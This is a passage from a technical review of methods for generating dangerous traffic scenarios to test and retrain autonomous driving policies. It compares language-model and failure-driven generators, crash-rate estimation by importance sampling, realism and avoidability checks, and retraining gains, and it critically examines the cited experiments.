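This comparison favours AED because it trained different attackers for each accident type, while VDARS used the same general reward every time. The three VDARS rates add up to 76%, so VDARS also caused at-fault accidents in most runs, but spread them over several types. A fairer baseline would have used three hand-written rewards, one for each type. AED's advantage was also smaller at a roundabout, where its rates against the same policy were between 7% and 11%, compared with 3% to 11% for VDARS.

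In one setting, with a different policy and three attackers on the motorway, the additional reward raised the rate of left-lane-change accidents from 32.2% to 88.9%. This gain came from crash data, not from GPT-4o's knowledge of traffic. AED is therefore good evidence that asking for each accident type separately prevents a search from converging on a single type. It is weaker evidence that a language model can discover types nobody had thought of, because the experiments covered only three familiar ones.

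### Does general knowledge reach new situations?

According to the survey *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), language models create rare movements and arrangements of traffic beyond normal driving. In the budget example, this ability lets the model find families that the failure-driven generator has never encountered.

The main objection to such a list is that it wastes tests. In the example, the policy already handles 32 of the 40 families, which take up 96 of the 120 scenes. According to *Seeking to Collide* (2025), almost all generators driven by language models work mostly offline and don't adapt a scene after running it, so they can't move tests away from such families. Passed scenes give only a little reassurance, since the policy passes all three scenes of a failing family 34% of the time in the example.

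Critics also object that a model returns well-known hazards, and Song and colleagues list poor generalisation to underrepresented data among the common limitations of generative AI in this field. This objection is weaker than the one about wasted tests, because a policy may still fail on a well-known hazard. Autoware did worst with a familiar one, a pedestrian crossing the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

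*Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) measured how varied model-written scenes are by comparing their text descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new scenarios based on ten real driving scenes, and a second model scored how similar the descriptions were in meaning. In the first of five layers of description, the generated sets scored 0.81 to 0.88 and the real scenes scored 0.92, so the generated text was more varied. However, ten scenes are a small reference set, and two different descriptions can still lead to nearly identical driving.

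Changing a language model's scenes after it generates them can also add variety. *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses a language model to turn accident reports into scenes, then changes and recombines parts of them to cover more types of surroundings and interactions.

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) compared scenes after running them. In their system, a small language model writes ten scenes at a time and receives the results of recent runs. When crashes stop becoming more frequent or earlier, a stronger model suggests a new direction. They compared their system with ChatScene, which received no such feedback, and PAFOT, a genetic search that repeatedly alters the most dangerous scenes found so far.

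Each scene in Teach-to-Crash has two attacking cars and six time steps. At each step, a car has one of eight positions around the ego vehicle and one of seven speed ranges. The list of these 12 position-and-speed pairs is the scene's fingerprint. Novelty measures how different two fingerprints are:

difference = 1 − (pairs in both scenes) / (pairs in either scene)

If two scenes share six of their 12 pairs, there are 18 different pairs in total, and the difference is 1 − 6/18, or 0.67. In the first of two experiments, the results were as follows:

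| Method | Novelty | Scenes with a crash | Distinct crash fingerprints per scene | Share of crashes with a distinct fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach-to-Crash | 0.539 | 91.1% | 0.901 | 99% |
| ChatScene | 0.522 | 52.4% | 0.519 | 99% |
| PAFOT | 0.336 | 77.7% | 0.501 | 65% |

Source: Ghazal and colleagues; the last column divides the fourth by the third.

Ghazal and colleagues conclude that ChatScene's varied descriptions produce a narrower range of crashes. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that ChatScene causes fewer crashes. Nearly all of its crashes differ from one another, as do Teach-to-Crash's, and only the genetic search clearly repeats crashes. Feedback therefore seems to have raised the crash rate of model-written scenes without reducing their variety, although the two systems also differ in other ways.

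These figures don't measure coverage of the policy's faults. With 56 combinations for each of 12 pairs, there are almost 10²¹ possible fingerprints, so hundreds of crashes caused by the same late braking could count as distinct. The tests also used a single highway map without pedestrians, and none of the competing methods rewarded variety during its search.

### Why neither set gives a crash rate

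In the budget example, the same policy fails in 6% of the scenes when the tester spreads them over the model's list and in 30% when the generator targets known failures. Neither figure measures how often the policy would crash on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) explains that crash rates from predefined scenarios are unreliable because the scenarios don't occur with the same frequency as in real traffic.

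The importance-sampling weight p(x)/q(x) corrects for this difference. When a scene unfolds step by step, the weight is a product:

weight = product over time steps of (natural probability of the other vehicles' actions / their probability in the test)

Suppose, in another invented example, that a neighbouring car cuts in on 1 in 1,000 natural drives and 1 in 5 tests. After cutting in, it brakes hard 1% of the time in natural driving and 50% of the time in tests. The policy crashes whenever both happen. Each such crash has a weight of (0.001 / 0.2) × (0.01 / 0.5) = 0.0001. About 300 out of 3,000 tests end in this crash, so the estimated rate is 300 × 0.0001 / 3,000, or one crash in 100,000 drives, compared with one in ten without the weights.

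The correction can fail badly if the generator rarely produces a failure that is more common in real driving. Suppose the policy also crashes in a situation that occurs on one real drive in 10,000 but in only one test in a million. This situation will almost certainly not appear in the 3,000 tests, and the estimate will be 11 times too low. If it does appear once, its weight is 100 and the estimate jumps to about 3%, which is 300 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models rather than driving, calls this problem under-coverage.

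Mixing natural scenes into the test partly solves this problem, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does when it evaluates language models. If a tenth of the scenes come from natural traffic, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the huge jump, but the neglected crash still has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests.

Computing q(x) is hard when a language model writes the scenes, because many texts can produce the same scene. "The car in front brakes suddenly" and "the lead vehicle stops hard" might lead to identical programs, and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all such wordings. Code retrieval, repairs and selection also change q(x). ChatScene, for example, keeps only two of every 50 runs.

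One way around this is to use the model only to list families and to draw the speeds and gaps from recorded traffic. If the families don't overlap, the tester can then calculate

minimum crash rate = sum over listed families of (share of drives containing the family × failure rate within it)

This requires data on how often each family occurs, but not the probability of any text, and it counts every unlisted family as zero.

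Search methods can exclude some scenarios entirely. CAT, for example, always uses the highest-scoring of 32 candidate paths, so the other 31 have no chance of appearing in that test. Importance sampling, which reweights test results to match natural traffic, works only if q(x), the probability of generating scenario x, is above zero for every crash scenario that can occur in natural traffic.

### Estimating the rate with mostly normal traffic

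*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator designed to meet this condition. Most vehicles behave naturally all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Because the generator sets that probability, it can calculate the weight exactly.

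In a related task, where the goal was to make the policy crash as often as possible, ordinary reinforcement learning failed because dangerous moments were too rare to learn from. The researchers removed every time step without immediate danger from the training data, 99.3% of the total, and connected the remaining ones. The network then learned to cause crashes. To estimate the crash rate, they used a reward that penalises crashes with large weights, since a few of those can make the estimate vary widely.

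In a simulated two-lane highway test, the policy crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives, about 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate from 234 million ordinary simulated drives. The method needed about 91,000 drives to reach the precision that took 190 million drives in natural traffic. The same test environment gave an accurate rate for a second policy without retraining, so a good rate estimate doesn't require a generator tailored to each policy's faults.

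Liu, Wang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used a related method for Autoware's 3,500 laps. They estimated that Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. But the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes resembled real ones, which partly explains the match. They also gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so the estimate excludes perception failures.

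The traffic model also limits the estimate. If the model has no wrong-way drivers, their probability p(x) is zero, and the calculated crash rate leaves out crashes with them.

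## Which scenes are realistic, and which crashes could be avoided?

A test crash reveals little about the policy if the other car moved in a way no car can, or if no driver could have escaped. Papers often treat both problems as a lack of realism, together with two others. A useful scene has to meet four requirements, and each needs its own measure:

| Requirement | Typical measure | Scene that fails it |
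|---|---|---|
| The scene obeys physics | Share of vehicles with impossible acceleration or steering | A car stops dead from 50 km/h within a metre |
| Road users behave as people do | Distance from recorded speeds and accelerations | A driver chases the ego vehicle across three lanes to hit it |
| The scene happens often enough to matter | Probability under a traffic model, or frequency in driving and crash records | An elephant walks along a motorway |
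| A competent driver could have avoided the crash | Search for an escape path | A lorry hits the ego vehicle from behind at a red light |

A scene can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The lorry at the red light is physically ordinary and typical of human error, but a stationary car can do almost nothing to avoid it. A wrong-way driver visible from 200 metres is rare, but leaves the car plenty of time to react.

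Enforcing one requirement can increase violations of another. When Wang and colleagues filtered KG-ASG's scenes by traffic rules alone, the share with excessive acceleration rose from 58.8% to 89.8%, because many of the legal paths were harsh.

Many papers measure human-like behaviour with the Wasserstein distance, which is calculated by sorting the generated and recorded values, pairing them in order and averaging the differences. If three recorded cars drive at 28, 30 and 32 metres per second and three generated ones at 26, 31 and 36, the distance is (2 + 1 + 4) / 3, or 2.3 metres per second. The measure doesn't capture when or why a driver does something. Generated cars that brake hard on an empty road and accelerate towards a queue can score a perfect 0 if their overall mix of values matches the recordings.

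### Why a search makes the gap too small

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second on a motorway, and another car moves into its lane at a steady 15. To avoid a collision by braking, the ego vehicle needs

gap > Δv × reaction time + Δv² / (2 × b)

where Δv is the difference in speed, here 10 metres per second, and b is the braking strength. With hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the second term is 6.25 metres.

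| Gap at the cut-in | Ego reacts instantly | Ego reacts after 0.5 seconds | Ego reacts after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 13.75 m to spare | 8.75 m to spare | 3.75 m to spare |
| 12 m | 5.75 m to spare | 0.75 m to spare | crash |
| 8 m | 1.75 m to spare | crash | crash |
| 4 m | crash | crash | crash |

A policy that takes half a second to react crashes at any gap below 11.25 metres. A gap of 11 metres would be the most informative test, since a policy that reacted slightly faster would avoid the crash. But a search will usually favour smaller gaps. If its score rises with impact speed, a gap of 4 metres scores higher than one of 8, because the cars collide with a speed difference of 10 metres per second instead of 7.2. If the score instead rewards attacks that work every time, 4 metres still scores higher, because no braking can prevent a crash when the gap is below 6.25 metres.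 The smaller gap also requires the other driver to behave less normally and makes the scene rarer.

Steering can sometimes avoid a crash that braking can't, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed difference, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it. But an attack can block the swerve too. KG-ASG uses supporting vehicles to reduce the ego vehicle's room to escape, and Wang and colleagues don't check whether any escape remains.

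Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on the assumed driver. With an 8-metre gap, a machine that brakes instantly would avoid a crash that a person who takes a second to react would not. A developer may want to hold software to the standard of instant braking, but software that fails it may still drive as well as a competent person.

### Penalties and escape paths

One way to keep scenes realistic is to penalise improbable behaviour, as Adaptive Stress Testing and STRIVE do, although STRIVE almost removes the penalty for the attacker. Penalising improbable behaviour doesn't identify unavoidable crashes, because fairly common behaviour can cause them, such as a lorry driver braking too late at a red light.

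After STRIVE finds a crash, Rempe and colleagues therefore run a second search for a collision-free path that the ego vehicle could have taken. They set aside scenes where the search finds none. They decided against the simpler rule of forbidding the attacker to hit the path that the ego vehicle drove in the original recording. That rule would guarantee one escape path, but it would also exclude attacks that the ego vehicle could avoid by driving differently.

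Searching for an escape path after a crash can make the crash seem more avoidable than it was. If the search uses the attacker's whole path, it may find an escape that requires the car to brake before the attacker does anything suspicious. A stricter check would allow evasive action only after the danger becomes visible and a reaction time has passed.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, build the check into the attack itself. They define a value for each state s of the ego vehicle and its surroundings:

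V(s) = min over driving policies of [max over future times t of h(s_t)]

Here h is −1 while every other vehicle is beyond a set safety distance, and positive otherwise. V(s) is the value of h at the worst moment of a drive under the best possible policy. If V(s) is positive, no policy can keep the safety distance. The states where V(s) is zero or less form the "largest feasible region".

FREA estimates V from drives by several algorithms, because a single policy would reveal only the escapes it uses. The attacking vehicle earns its normal reward only while the ego vehicle stays inside the region. If the ego vehicle leaves the region, the attacker learns to reduce the danger instead. The strongest permitted attack therefore pushes the ego vehicle to the edge of the region. In the cut-in example, if braking were the only escape, an attacker that followed this rule perfectly would leave a gap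 of slightly more than 6.25 metres plus the safety distance.

In the CARLA simulator, FREA produced more near misses than ordinary traffic, but an attacker without the feasibility check produced the most. Chen and colleagues measured near misses by time to collision and by post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. The method depends on the accuracy of its estimate of V, which comes from a neural network. The feasibility check also tests whether any policy could escape, which is a more demanding standard than a human driver's reaction time.

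### Adjusting the strength of the attack

Most generators have a fixed balance between attack strength and realism. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) introduces SAGE, which lets the tester choose the balance for each test. It fine-tunes two versions of a generator with opposite preferences, one for strong attacks and one for realistic motion, and then mixes their network weights:

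new weights = w × attack version + (1 − w) × realistic version

The attacks should be mild when w is 0.2, and they are as strong as SAGE can make them when w is 1. Changing w requires no retraining. During fine-tuning, SAGE treats feasibility as a hard constraint, so a more effective attack can't compensate for an infeasible path.

Wang and colleagues compare SAGE at its strongest setting with other generators. Lower is better in every column except attack success:

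| Generator | Attack success | Penalty for implausible motion | Penalty for crossing lines | Distance from real speeds | Distance from real accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based attack | 100% | 5.61 | 7.72 | 8.55 | 2.08 |
| KG-ASG | 92.6% | 3.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 2.22 |
| CAT | 91.4% | 3.14 | 9.08 | 7.23 | 1.56 |
| SAGE | 76.2% | 2.48 | 1.08 | 8.09 | 2.10 |
| KING | 40.9% | 3.43 | 6.06 | 255.5 | 0.97 |

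CAT and SAGE show the expected trade-off. SAGE's attack success was 15 points lower, but its motion was smoother and it crossed far fewer lines. But a stronger attack isn't always less realistic. KG-ASG caused slightly more crashes than CAT, never crossed a line and matched real speeds much better, although its accelerations were less realistic. KING had the most realistic accelerations but by far the least realistic speeds, presumably because of a calculation fault or a few runaway vehicles. Reporting only one of these measures could make almost any of the generators look good. Wang and colleagues took the other generators' results from earlier papers, so small differences mean little.

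The ego vehicle in these tests replayed its recorded path and never reacted, so we can't tell from the attack success rate whether a crash was avoidable. Against a trained policy, which can brake and steer, the success rate fell to 39.0% for KG-ASG, 30.3% for CAT and 28.4% for SAGE. Many of the crashes in the first test probably happened only because the ego vehicle didn't react.

### What SPHINX's filters remove

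SPHINX accepts a new scene only if the scene runs in the simulator and obeys physics and traffic rules. The simulator check catches faults such as missing vehicle models or a car that starts inside a wall.

The physics filter limits acceleration, braking and steering to what a real car and its tyres can do. It also removes runs in which a vehicle skids or rolls over, unless the skid or rollover is part of the diagnosed failure. This makes the results easier to interpret, but real cars skid, and a policy trained on the remaining scenes will rarely encounter skidding.

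The third filter requires the other vehicles to stay in their lanes, drive in the correct direction, obey signals and give way. Do and colleagues want to attribute any crash to the policy, so the filter excludes crashes they consider unavoidable, such as one where a vehicle is forced the wrong way into oncoming traffic. Applied literally, it would also reject the scenes in their wrong-way test category and two of their four remedies for the wrong-way crash, which explicitly keep the wrong-way vehicle. It would reject many intersection crashes too, because they often involve a driver who doesn't give way. SPHINX presumably makes exceptions for the diagnosed hazard, but the paper doesn't describe any.

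The filter treats breaking a rule as if it made a crash unavoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle and a wrong-way car each drive at 12 metres per second. Braking alone doesn't help if the other driver keeps coming, so the ego vehicle has to move aside. Moving 2 metres sideways and straightening up again, with a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, takes

2 × √(2 / 3) = 1.6 seconds

With a reaction time of one second, the manoeuvre takes 2.6 seconds, during which the gap between the cars shrinks by about 63 metres. If the wrong-way car is visible from 100 metres and there is free space beside the ego vehicle, a competent driver can avoid it. If it only becomes visible at 30 metres, even an instant reaction is too late, although the other driver is breaking the same rule.

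A rule filter therefore removes avoidable crashes along with unavoidable ones. It discards scenes with drivers who run red lights, cut corners or fail to give way, whom a policy has to cope with on real roads. It can also let through unavoidable crashes in which nobody breaks a rule, such as when a tyre bursts and a neighbouring car veers into the ego vehicle. A better approach would be to check directly whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash, and to record rule violations separately as information about blame.

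### Plausible stories with the wrong numbers

A search often starts with recorded traffic and makes it less realistic by distorting it. In prior-driven scenes, the problem tends to be the motion, which a language model has to invent from a believable description. Drivers really do overtake and return to their lane too early, but the model may choose speeds and timing that no driver would.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorDrive*, use a language model for the story and a traffic model for the motion:

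1. The language model receives an instruction, such as a cut-in that ends in a rear-end collision. It drives both the attacker and the ego vehicle, choosing their accelerations for ten frames at a time.
2. A second language model reviews each plan and sends it back if it breaks a constraint or doesn't bring the requested crash closer.
3. The language model picks up to ten anchors per vehicle from the finished paths. Each anchor is a position and a time, such as the start of the lane change.
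4. A traffic model trained on recordings from German motorways generates new paths that pass close to the anchors. It is free to choose the motion in between, and the other vehicles can now react.

The printed example shows why the last step is useful. In the first ten frames, the language model has the attacker brake at a constant 3 metres per second squared, while its sideways acceleration jumps from 0.8 to 1.2 and then to 1.6.

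| Method | Crashes between attacker and ego vehicle | Distance from real speeds and accelerations | Attacker or ego vehicle leaves the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model edits recorded paths (LLMscenario) | 83% | 7.64 | 14% |
| AnchorDrive without new paths from the traffic model | 91% | 2.43 | 5% |
| Full AnchorDrive | 86% | 1.15 | 2% |
| Language model writes the goal, traffic model does the rest (LD-scene) | 69% | 0.72 | 6% |

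Source: Jiang and colleagues.

Generating new paths halved the distance from real driving and lowered the collision rate by only five points. LD-scene was even closer to real driving but caused fewer crashes. The results support using a traffic model for the motion, although the distance measure averages a figure for speed with one for acceleration, which have different units.

The collision rates measure how well the system follows instructions, not how well any policy drives, because the language model also controls the victim. In the printed example, the anchors keep the ego vehicle at a steady 25 metres per second. The attacker is already in the ego vehicle's lane for the last three seconds, and the gap closes at less than 2 metres per second. Slowing down slightly would have prevented the crash. The scene therefore easily meets the test of avoidability, but almost any working policy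 would avoid the crash. Jiang and colleagues don't measure avoidability, so it is unclear how typical this example is.

### Learning from dangerous driving

A generator can also learn dangerous behaviour from crash data. In *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a small network on the relative positions, directions and speeds of two vehicles at the moment of a crash. Their system, CRAG, then adjusts a normal traffic model in up to 30 small steps to move its predictions towards a chosen type of crash. The small steps are meant to preserve what the model has learned about ordinary driving.

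Compared with a baseline that chose the most dangerous of the traffic model's existing predictions, CRAG raised the rate of targeted collisions on one-way roads from 1.2% to 14.7% for the ego vehicle's left side and from 0.7% to 11.0% for its right side. For frontal collisions, the rate fell from 1.6% to 0.6%.

The crashes in these experiments are artificial, despite the paper's title. For the one-way roads, Lu and colleagues combined recordings of cars that had passed the same place at different times, so that they appeared to collide. For the intersections, they ran a traffic model until its road users crashed. CRAG's collisions mostly resemble these examples more closely than the baseline's do, but this doesn't show that either resembles real accidents. Lu and colleagues leave real accident data to future work.

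Real near misses are easier to obtain than real crashes. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes adversarial methods because real road users aren't trying to hit anyone. It trains a model on about 500 dangerous moments from driving logs, such as abrupt cut-ins, and about 10,000 simulated ones. The model learns to turn an ordinary scene into a dangerous one, and stopping the change partway produces a milder version.

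The model brought the time to collision below three seconds in 45.8% of scenes, compared with 30.2% for STRIVE built on the same traffic model. On average, 1.6% of road users collided, compared with 7.0% for STRIVE. Speeds and accelerations were also slightly closer to the recordings. But fewer collisions count as better in this comparison, even though STRIVE is designed to cause them. STRIVE's typical scene was also more dangerous, with a median shortest time to collision of 1.9 seconds instead of 2.2. Gong and colleagues therefore show that examples can make dangerous scenes more realistic, but they don't show that their scenes expose more faults in a particular policy.

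The experiments also show how scarce real dangerous scenes are. Training the final stage only on real ones gave a near-miss rate of 35.4%, compared with 58.3% when about half of the scenes were simulated.

### Which approach has the advantage?

Neither approach is clearly better at producing physically realistic motion. Realism depends more on whether a simulator or vehicle model calculates the motion, as in ChatScene and KING. A language model that writes paths directly tends to produce jumps.

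Failure-driven searches that use a traffic model are better at reproducing the details of human behaviour, but this advantage is smaller for the attacker, whose behaviour matters most. Language models are better at giving the attacker a believable reason for its mistake. AnchorDrive's results suggest that a combination is better than a language model alone, but nobody has used the same recordings and measures to compare how realistically the two approaches reproduce human behaviour.

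Failure-driven methods have an advantage in estimating how often a scenario occurs because many of them already include a traffic model that assigns probabilities, whereas a language model's description doesn't include a probability. Both approaches need separate data on the frequency of events missing from the recordings, such as wrong-way drivers.

The main risk of failure-driven generation is that it produces unavoidable crashes, because its search pushes towards them. A prior-driven generator does not have this bias unless someone selects its scenes by crash rate, as ChatScene does. An escape check largely removes the difference because it works on scenes from either source. KG-ASG, AnchorDrive and CRAG all combine several kinds of knowledge to make their scenes more realistic, but none includes an escape check.

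## Which scenes improve the policy more when it is retrained on them?

Retraining probably helps more when evidence of the policy's own failures shapes the training scenes, but by how much is uncertain. The largest reported gap, more than 20 percentage points, comes from a comparison with few controls. A more careful experiment found a gap of about six points, but it tested only how to divide scenes within one scenario family that people had chosen beforehand.

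### The comparison in SPHINX

Do and colleagues retrained four driving policies on scenes from ChatScene, LLM-Attacker or SPHINX. They then measured the share of test scenarios that each policy completed without an infraction:

| Policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
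| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

Source: Do and colleagues.

The policies range from DAVE-2, a simple camera-to-controls network from 2016, to RAP-ResNet, a planner from 2026. The tests cover cut-ins, sudden braking, parked vehicles pulling out, intersection collisions and wrong-way drivers. SPHINX came first in all 20 combinations of policy and test type.

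The gap between SPHINX and LLM-Attacker is probably not due to luck in the choice of test runs. The paper gives no error bars or scene counts, but one of its entries is 99.73%, which requires at least 364 runs if it is a simple success rate. With that many runs, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, far less than the gap.

Differences in training are a bigger worry. Do and colleagues attribute the gap directly to scene quality because every policy faced the same test, but that doesn't mean the policies were trained equally. The paper doesn't report how many scenes each generator supplied, how long each policy trained on them, or how many times SPHINX repeated its cycle of diagnosis and retraining. SPHINX's new rewards and attention targets may also account for part of the gap.

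The test set pools scenes from all the compared generators, but the paper doesn't give each one's share, which could affect which generator ranks higher. In an invented example with two generators, a policy retrained on A's scenes passes 95% of A's tests and 60% of B's, while a policy retrained on B's scenes passes 65% of A's tests and 90% of B's. If A supplies 80% of the pool, the policy retrained on A's scenes passes 88% of all tests and the other passes 70%. If A supplies 20%, they pass 67% and 85%.

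If SPHINX and its two rivals contributed equal numbers of test scenes, SPHINX's policies must have passed at least 78% of the rivals' scenes, which would be a strong result in itself. But the paper also doesn't state whether the test scenes were kept out of training.

LLM-Attacker beat ChatScene by an oddly consistent margin of 13.8 to 17.8 points in all 20 combinations, although the policies and test types differ greatly. The paper doesn't comment on this. Its description of the experiment also names a policy called MILE, while the results table lists TCP.

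LLM-Attacker also uses the policy's recent driving, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate failure evidence from general knowledge either. The three methods do rank in order of how much evidence about the policy they were designed to use, with SPHINX first and ChatScene last. But they also differ in their scene formats, their attackers and the simulators they were built for.

An ablation could measure how much the diagnosis contributes. It would run SPHINX with the same number of scenes and training steps, but give the planner only the fact that a collision occurred, or a diagnosis of a different policy. If success stayed near 90%, the diagnosis would have contributed little. Do and colleagues report no such test. Their results show that the whole SPHINX procedure greatly improved four policies on this pool of scenes, but not how much of the improvement came from explaining the failures.

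### A controlled test of failure feedback

Luo and colleagues ran a much more controlled comparison. To test whether their failure map helps, they trained ReCogDrive on scenes of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. They compared several rules for choosing scenes, using the same number of training steps for each.

Four versions shared the same first round, which spread its scenes evenly over the difficulty levels, and differed only after that. The table shows the collision-free rate, the share of planned paths that don't hit the pedestrian, for 1,089 plans from 200 test scenarios that weren't used for training or model selection.

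| Rule for choosing later scenes | 40,000 steps | 60,000 steps | 80,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure map, updated every round | 66.7% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.1% |
| Failure map, frozen after the first round | 66.7% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Equal numbers at each difficulty | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Random choice | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

Source: Luo and colleagues.

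Two other versions trained on the equal or random scenes in one stage instead of several rounds, and reached 69.5% and 67.6%. Without feedback, then, splitting the training into rounds made little difference.

The updated map ended six points ahead of equal or random scenes. This is good evidence for failure feedback, because the scene family, the expert demonstrations and the amount of training were the same. But the policy started at 39.0% and gained 30 points without any feedback, compared with 36 with the updated map, so about five sixths of the improvement came from training on the right family of scenes.

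The benefit of updating the map is less certain, since it is only 2.8 points and appears only in the last 20,000 steps. When Luo and colleagues resampled the 20 street scenes used in the test, the 95% interval for the best result ran from 71.5% to 78.7%. That includes the frozen map's 72.3% but not the 69.1% for equal or random scenes. The interval is only a rough guide to these differences because every version was tested on the same streets.

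It also leaves out chance differences between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs. In an additional experiment, the researchers kept the model from a fourth round even though it hadn't improved on the development scenes, and its collision-free rate on the test set was 70.1% instead of 75.1%. That 5-point drop after one round of training is almost as large as the whole advantage of feedback, which suggests that chance differences between runs could matter.

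Some of that advantage may also come from slower driving. In copies of the test scenes without a pedestrian, the plans of the two versions with a failure map covered about 67% of the distance that the expert's did, compared with 69% to 76% for the other four versions.

The experiment supports using failure rates to decide how many scenes of each difficulty to generate. It doesn't test whether failure feedback can discover a new family of scenes. A language model could have suggested the family used here, and the experiment provides no evidence against using one to suggest families. The feedback consisted of measured failure rates, so the result doesn't support using written diagnoses like those in SPHINX.

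### Gains reported for other generators

Several other papers report large improvements after retraining. "Baseline" in this table means the policy without the generated scenes:

| Generator | Simulator | Baseline | Test scenes | Baseline crash rate | Crash rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene | CARLA | Same policy before retraining | Pool from five generators | 55.9% | 4.3% |
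| ScenGE | CARLA | Not reported | Scenes on two unseen routes | Not reported | 3.1% |
| LLM-Attacker | MetaDrive | Trained only on recorded traffic | Two attackers chosen by LLM-Attacker | 45.1% | 23.8% |
| CAT | MetaDrive | Trained only on ordinary traffic | Dangerous scenes from CurricuVLM | 39.7% | 32.1% |
| CurricuVLM | MetaDrive | Trained only on ordinary traffic | Dangerous scenes from CurricuVLM | 39.7% | 25.1% |

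Sources: Zhang and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Mei and colleagues; Sheng and colleagues for the last two rows.

These figures can't be used to rank the generators, because the policies, simulators and starting points differ, and the generators supplied some or all of the test scenes. The final crash rate depends as much on how hard the test is as on how useful the training was.

ChatScene's 4.3% is far better than LLM-Attacker's 23.8%, for example, but the two policies were tested on very different tasks. ChatScene retrained a separate copy of the policy for each of eight traffic situations and tested it only on that situation. A copy retrained to deal with red-light runners was never tested on whether it could still change lanes. LLM-Attacker's policy had to handle 100 varied scenes from recorded traffic.

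Within its own setting, the ChatScene experiment is a fairly good comparison. Each of the five generators supplied about 80 training scenes per situation, and each copy of the policy trained for 500 simulated runs. Each generator also supplied about a fifth of the test scenes, so ChatScene had no special advantage in the tests. The policy crashed in 4.3% of the tests after training on ChatScene's scenes and in 13.5% after training on the best rival's. ChatScene did best in six of the eight situations.

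But this result doesn't reflect general knowledge alone, because Zhang and colleagues retrained the same stand-in policy whose crashes had determined which scenes they kept. The training scenes from both ChatScene and its rivals therefore contained evidence of that policy's own failures. Like the higher crash rates it caused in testing, ChatScene's lead may come from its additional descriptions and repeated refitting rather than from the language model's knowledge.

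ScenGE's lead over ChatScene is too small and uncertain to interpret. All ten figures that Liu and colleagues give for the five rival methods are identical to those in the ChatScene paper, which suggests that they copied the figures rather than rerunning the methods. If so, the crash rates of 3.1% for ScenGE and 4.3% for ChatScene may come from different test scenes. Even if both were tested on the same set of about 800 scenes, those rates would mean roughly 25 crashes for ScenGE and 34 for ChatScene.

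Liu and colleagues also compared the policy with real driving, using 140 selected segments from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city traffic. The segments contained possible dangers, such as a pedestrian standing by the road. After retraining, the policy's path was 21.7% closer to the recorded one. Staying close to the recorded path suggests normal driving, but it doesn't show that the policy would have avoided the pedestrian.

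The LLM-Attacker experiment gives the clearest evidence that a language model can improve retraining. Mei and colleagues compared attackers chosen by the language model's program with attackers chosen by the kinetic field, the hand-written danger formula. Both versions used two attackers per scene and the same method for calculating their paths, so only the choice of attacker differed:

| Training scenes | Crash rate in ordinary traffic | Crash rate with two attackers | Route completed in ordinary traffic |
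|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 22.6% | 45.1% | 74.5% |
| Plus attackers chosen by the formula | 19.5% | 37.4% | 61.9% |
| Plus attackers chosen by the language model's program | 8.8% | 23.8% | 75.4% |

Source: Mei and colleagues.

The test with two attackers favours the language model's program, because that program also picked the test attackers. The program still led by almost 11 points in ordinary traffic, where the test doesn't have this bias. However, only the program was tuned. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the formula's results varied widely between runs.

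Sheng and colleagues compared CurricuVLM, which uses a diagnosis, with Niu and colleagues' accident predictor, which uses a simpler kind of failure evidence. In dangerous scenes, the crash rates were 25.1% with CurricuVLM and 26.2% with the predictor, each with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points over three runs. In ordinary traffic, the rate was slightly lower with the predictor, at 15.1% against 16.0%.

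The vision-language model's analysis therefore gave no clear advantage in avoiding crashes, even though CurricuVLM's own generator had made the dangerous test scenes. But CurricuVLM's policy completed more of the route in those scenes, 73.4% versus 64.3%. That is a real benefit, since a car that drives further has more chances to crash.

CurricuVLM also did better when it kept generating new scenes as the policy changed. Without generation during training, its crash rate in dangerous scenes was 31.5%. This fits the small benefit of updating the failure map.

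### Policies that learn to stop

Retraining on dangerous scenes can teach a policy to avoid nearly every crash by hardly moving. Zhang and colleagues found that their policy began to stop the car when they trained it for too long. They therefore tested it every 50 runs and reported the version with the fewest collisions among those that completed more than 30% of the route on average. They chose 30% because the danger usually appears after that point. A policy that drives up to the danger and then stops could still meet this requirement.

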